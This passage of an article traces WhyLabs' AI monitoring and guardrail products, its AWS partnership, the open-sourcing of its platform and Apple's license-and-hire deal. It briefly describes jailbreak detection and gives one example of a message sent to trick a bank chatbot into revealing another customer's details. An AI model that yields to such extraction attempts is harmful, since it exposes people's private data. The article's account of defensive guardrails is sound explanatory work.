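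The scores are only indirect evidence of a problem. A new kind of jailbreak may get a low score for similarity to known jailbreaks, and an innocent question about how jailbreaks work may get a high one. False statements are even harder to detect, because a wrong answer can be polite, relevant and easy to read.

On November 14, 2023, WhyLabs (2023) announced a Strategic Collaboration Agreement with AWS, the cloud business of Visnjic's former employer, Amazon. The agreement was meant to make it easier for AWS customers to use the WhyLabs platform with models they built on AWS. WhyLabs also began using language models from Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service, to evaluate responses and look for false statements. Visnjic said WhyLabs was drawing on AWS to help every organization use generative AI safely.

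The platform was also for sale in AWS Marketplace, where companies can buy software through their existing AWS account. This helped with the approval problem because customers did not have to set up a new supplier. The announcement quoted two users, the job site Glassdoor and the fraud detection company Snappt, and gave no financial terms.

### From alerts to guardrails

WhyLabs launched its AI Control Center on April 24, 2024. It had three parts. Observe contained the existing monitoring tools, Secure added guardrails, and Optimize helped customers improve their models with the data they had recorded. In the press release, Visnjic said that passive observability was no longer enough because "you cannot afford a 5-minute delay" in learning about a jailbreak.

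Her argument applies, for example, when someone sends a bank's chatbot a message designed to extract another customer's details. A monitoring tool scores the message, adds the score to that hour's profile and perhaps alerts an engineer, but by then the chatbot has replied. A guardrail scores the message before the model receives it and, if the score passes a limit, can block the message and send a prepared reply instead. It can check the model's response in the same way before the customer sees it.

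WhyLabs already had a form of blocking in whylogs. Version 1, planned for May 2022, let engineers set rules for their data, such as a permitted range for a column, and stop an automated process when a batch broke them. Those rules applied to a whole batch, whereas a guardrail has to check a single message while someone is waiting for an answer. Its mistakes are also more serious than a false alert, because a false block turns away a customer rather than wasting some of an engineer's time.

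Visnjic said that the new safeguards worked in under 300 milliseconds and detected threats with 93% accuracy. She did not explain how WhyLabs had measured accuracy, which matters because attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 messages were attacks, a guardrail that correctly classified 93% of attacks and 93% of harmless messages would catch 93 attacks but also block 6,993 harmless messages. Only about one in 76 blocked messages would be an attack. A guardrail that blocked nothing would classify 99.9% of the messages correctly. Customers could adjust the sensitivity, but a stricter limit generally blocks more harmless messages as well as more attacks.

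Guardrails also changed the privacy arrangement. A profile of earlier messages could not be used to judge a new one, so the software now had to read the text itself as well as collect statistics. According to WhyLabs' *Data Security and Privacy*, it did this inside the customer's own private cloud. The product could also save raw prompts and responses for later use, but WhyLabs said that these never left the customer's systems, in keeping with its original promise about raw data.

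WhyLabs gave two different figures that day for how much faster its customers resolved AI problems. Its launch post, *AI Observability is Dead, Long Live AI Observability!* (2024), says 10 times faster. The company's press release says 20 times, and adds that teams cut manual work by more than 80%. Neither says how long the work took before. The release also claims thousands of developers as users, at organizations including the payments company Block, Regions Bank and Glassdoor. Glassdoor and Yoodli, which makes a speech coaching app, praised the new platform in the release, but neither reported how many attacks it had stopped.

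## The end of WhyLabs and the move to Apple, 2025 onward

In January 2025, nine months after launching its AI Control Center, WhyLabs released the platform's code for anyone to use and set a closing date for its own hosted service. At about the same time, it reached an agreement with Apple. Neither company announced the deal, and the public learned of it months later from a European Union list, an investor's web page and some LinkedIn profiles. The events of 2025 ran as follows:

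- January 23: WhyLabs made its platform an open-source project.
- January 24: The European Commission's public list of technology deals gives this date for Apple's agreement with WhyLabs.
- March 9: The hosted service was due to close, which gave existing customers 45 days to move.
- May 26: Boyce (2025), in *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting, WhyLabs to EU regulators*, told readers of MLex, a regulatory news service, that Apple had informed the Commission.
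- Around the middle of the year: GeekWire reported that Apple appeared to be acquiring WhyLabs. Its clues were AI Fund's portfolio page, which said the company "was acquired in 2025", and the LinkedIn page of Perry Wu, a former partner at AI Fund.
- Later in 2025: GeekWire reported that all four founders were working at Apple.

### Why Apple reported the deal

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law with special rules for very large digital platforms, required Apple to tell the Commission about deals of this kind. Apple is one of seven "gatekeepers", the companies that run these platforms. A gatekeeper must report any planned "concentration" with a business that provides digital services or enables the collection of data. A concentration is, broadly, a merger or a lasting change in who controls a business.

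Ordinary merger rules apply only above certain thresholds, mostly based on revenue, and a startup like WhyLabs would probably fall far below them. The Digital Markets Act has no such minimum, but gatekeepers only have to inform the Commission of a deal and do not need its permission to go ahead. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), the reports help the Commission follow gatekeepers' activity in digital markets. The Commission also passes them to the EU's member states, which can decide whether to review a deal themselves. Gatekeepers had reported 55 planned deals by the end of 2025, and the vast majority of that year's acquisitions concerned AI.

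Being on the list does not prove that a deal was legally an acquisition. The European Commission says gatekeepers reported several deals only as a precaution, including some involving small companies they wanted mainly for their employees. It does not name those companies, so it is unclear whether WhyLabs is among them.

### What Apple acquired

According to the EU description quoted by GeekWire, Apple would gain the right to recruit "certain" WhyLabs staff who were based in the Americas, along with a worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable license to use all of the company's intellectual property. The license is non-exclusive, so WhyLabs can grant the same rights to others. Most reports describe the deal more broadly, saying that Apple "acquired" or "bought" WhyLabs.

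A company that buys all the shares in another gets the whole business, including its code, customer contracts and debts. Apple agreed to buy the "entire issued share capital" of PlasmaSolve, a materials science company, according to MacRumors' *Apple Acquisition*. A buyer can also take particular assets and leave the rest, as Apple did with invrs.io, a one-person company that worked on AI-guided optical design, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Next Acquisition Revealed* (2026).

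The closest match to the WhyLabs deal is Apple's agreement with Animato, which made animated avatars for video chats. MacRumors' *Apple Taps Virtual Avatar Firm Animato's Expertise and Intellectual Property* (2026) describes the Animato agreement as a "structured acqui-hire". In an acqui-hire, the buyer mainly wants the staff.

| Company | What Apple agreed to obtain |
|---|---|
| PlasmaSolve | All the shares, and the right to hire certain staff |
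| TrueMeeting | Technology, intellectual property, physical assets and staff |
| invrs.io | Certain assets and the only employee |
| Animato | The right to hire certain staff, a non-exclusive license and the patent applications |
| WhyLabs | The right to hire certain staff and a non-exclusive license |

Reporters have described these deals differently. Road to VR's *Apple Acquires Key Talent & Patents Behind AI Avatar Company 'Animato'* uses "acquires" in its headline but explains that Apple was not buying the company outright. Boyce wrote of an "acquisition of assets and staff" at TrueMeeting, another avatar company, but only of a "deal to hire employees" at WhyLabs. The second phrase is more accurate, although it omits the license. The technology news site AppleInsider wrote that Apple had bought both companies.

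"Acquired" is a fair summary of the outcome for the founders and investors, since the leaders of WhyLabs went to Apple and the business closed, but it is misleading about the company itself. Nothing in the quoted description indicates that Apple received shares in WhyLabs or took on any duties to its customers. WhyLabs kept its intellectual property and had to wind down its own service.

The right to make job offers did not oblige employees to accept them. The description covers only "certain" staff in the Americas. If WhyLabs still employed people in Serbia in 2025, where it had a small office in 2021, they were outside this part of the deal.

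No price is public. The $37 million valuation from 2021 is a poor guide, because it was more than three years old and applied to the whole company. The $200 million that Apple paid in 2020 for Xnor, the other Seattle spin-out from AI2, is also a poor guide, because Apple bought that company outright. Even a published figure could be hard to interpret, because in a deal like this one a buyer can pay the company for the license and pay the employees separately through salaries and shares. Only the license payment could reach the investors.

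### A license for Apple and a license for everyone

WhyLabs released its code one day before the date on the EU list. The public release was compatible with Apple's license, although companies don't usually pay for something that is about to be free. If Apple had wanted an exclusive license, WhyLabs could not have given everyone else the right to use the same code.

WhyLabs' open-source license, Apache 2, is itself worldwide, perpetual, non-exclusive and irrevocable, except that users who sue over patents in the software lose their patent rights under the license. Apple could therefore have used the published code without a special agreement. It probably wanted its own license because that license covers all of WhyLabs' intellectual property, which may include unpublished code, designs and research. A private license can also omit Apache 2's conditions, such as the requirement to keep copyright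 notices in distributed copies. Neither company has explained its reasons.

### When the deal took shape

GeekWire suggested that the deal came together in 2024, inferring this from the January 24 date and the EU's practice of publishing deals at least four months after hearing of them. AppleInsider said that the dates on the list are publication dates and put the deal in the last quarter of 2024.

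January 24 is more likely the day Apple filed its report. The European Commission says it aims to publish each summary no earlier than four months after receiving the information. Four months after January 24 was Saturday, May 24, and Boyce's article appeared two days later. If the Commission had published the entry in January, a news service specializing in regulation would have taken four months to notice it. The Animato deal follows the same pattern, with a filing dated January 19, 2026 and a MacRumors report on May 19.

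Article 14 of the Act, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 3 (Art. 5 - 15)*, requires a gatekeeper to report a deal after the parties have agreed to it and before they carry it out. If Apple followed this rule, it had reached an agreement with WhyLabs by January 24, the filing date.

Apple and WhyLabs may have agreed well before that. Apple's purchase of Pixelmator, a maker of image editing software, became public in November 2024, but AppleInsider notes that the EU list dates it February 11, 2025. If that is also a filing date, Apple can take months to report a deal. WhyLabs also needed time to negotiate and to prepare its code for release on January 23. The talks probably began in 2024, as GeekWire thought, but the date on the list alone does not show this.

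### What the open-source release gave users

WhyLabs had already published its libraries whylogs and LangKit. In January 2025 it also published the platform that customers had been using as a hosted service. According to WhyLabs, anyone could now download the software, run it on their own machines, change it and use it commercially.

Running the platform takes more work than signing up for the hosted service did, because customers now have to provide the servers and maintain the system themselves. Some of the dashboards and graphs depend on Highcharts, a charting library with a restrictive license, so WhyLabs removed the direct references to it before publishing the code. Anyone who wants to build the platform has to buy the right Highcharts license, then run a script that restores the references.

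WhyLabs accepts no outside contributions or requests for new features, and it does not promise to fix faults. In one answer in its instructions, it invites users to report bugs on GitHub, where the code is stored, but in the next it says the team cannot change the code in response to feedback. In practice, users who find a fault have to repair their own copy. The Apache 2 license allows them to publish the repaired version, so former customers could maintain the platform together under another name.

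The lack of updates affects some parts of the product more than others. A histogram of purchase values will be as useful in five years as it is now, provided the surrounding software still runs. A guardrail that compares messages with known jailbreaks becomes less effective as people invent new jailbreaks, unless someone keeps adding examples.

WhyLabs offered data exports to enterprise customers with an active subscription, but did not mention an export for free users. Without one, free users would lose their stored summaries when the service closed. Customers had always kept their own raw records, however, so a shop that still had last December's sales could run whylogs on them again to recreate the summaries for comparison with the next December.

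In November 2025, the WhyLabs home page had a banner about the open-source project, but the text below it still advertised a hosted service for healthcare and finance companies, eight months after that service was due to end. GeekWire had found a notice on the website about "discontinuing operations".

The code was still public in June 2026, when WhyLabs's GitHub page listed 40 code repositories. Users had given the platform 66 stars, which work like bookmarks, compared with about 2,800 for whylogs and 990 for LangKit. Stars are a rough measure, and whylogs had been public for more than four years longer, but relatively few people seem to have taken up the full platform.

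### The founders at Apple

Visnjic became an engineering leader at Apple, according to GeekWire, which took the founders' jobs from LinkedIn. Andy Dang became a principal engineer, Sam Gracie a principal designer and Maria Karaivanova a product leader. Visnjic had been a chief executive for about five years before she returned to engineering at a large company.

LinkedIn profiles are usually accurate about a person's employer, because colleagues can see them, but they give less detail about the work. "Engineering leader" may be a description rather than a formal title, and it does not show which products Visnjic works on, how many people report to her, or whether the four founders are on one team. GeekWire describes the jobs as AI-related. Apple and the executives of WhyLabs did not answer its questions.

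AppleInsider linked the deal to Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI features, because WhyLabs made tools to detect false statements and stop chatbots from revealing private data. This is a reasonable guess, but a company of Apple's size also runs many models that customers never see, and the founders' experience would be just as useful there.

Apple has since made another deal in a related field. MacRumors reported in July 2026 that Apple had told the EU in March that it had agreed to hire employees and buy certain assets from SigScalr, which made an open-source observability platform for ordinary software. No public information connects that deal with Visnjic or her colleagues.

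GeekWire's report from later in 2025 is the last confirmed information about Visnjic's job. No talk, interview or publication of hers from 2026 has been found, so it is not certain that she still holds the same position.
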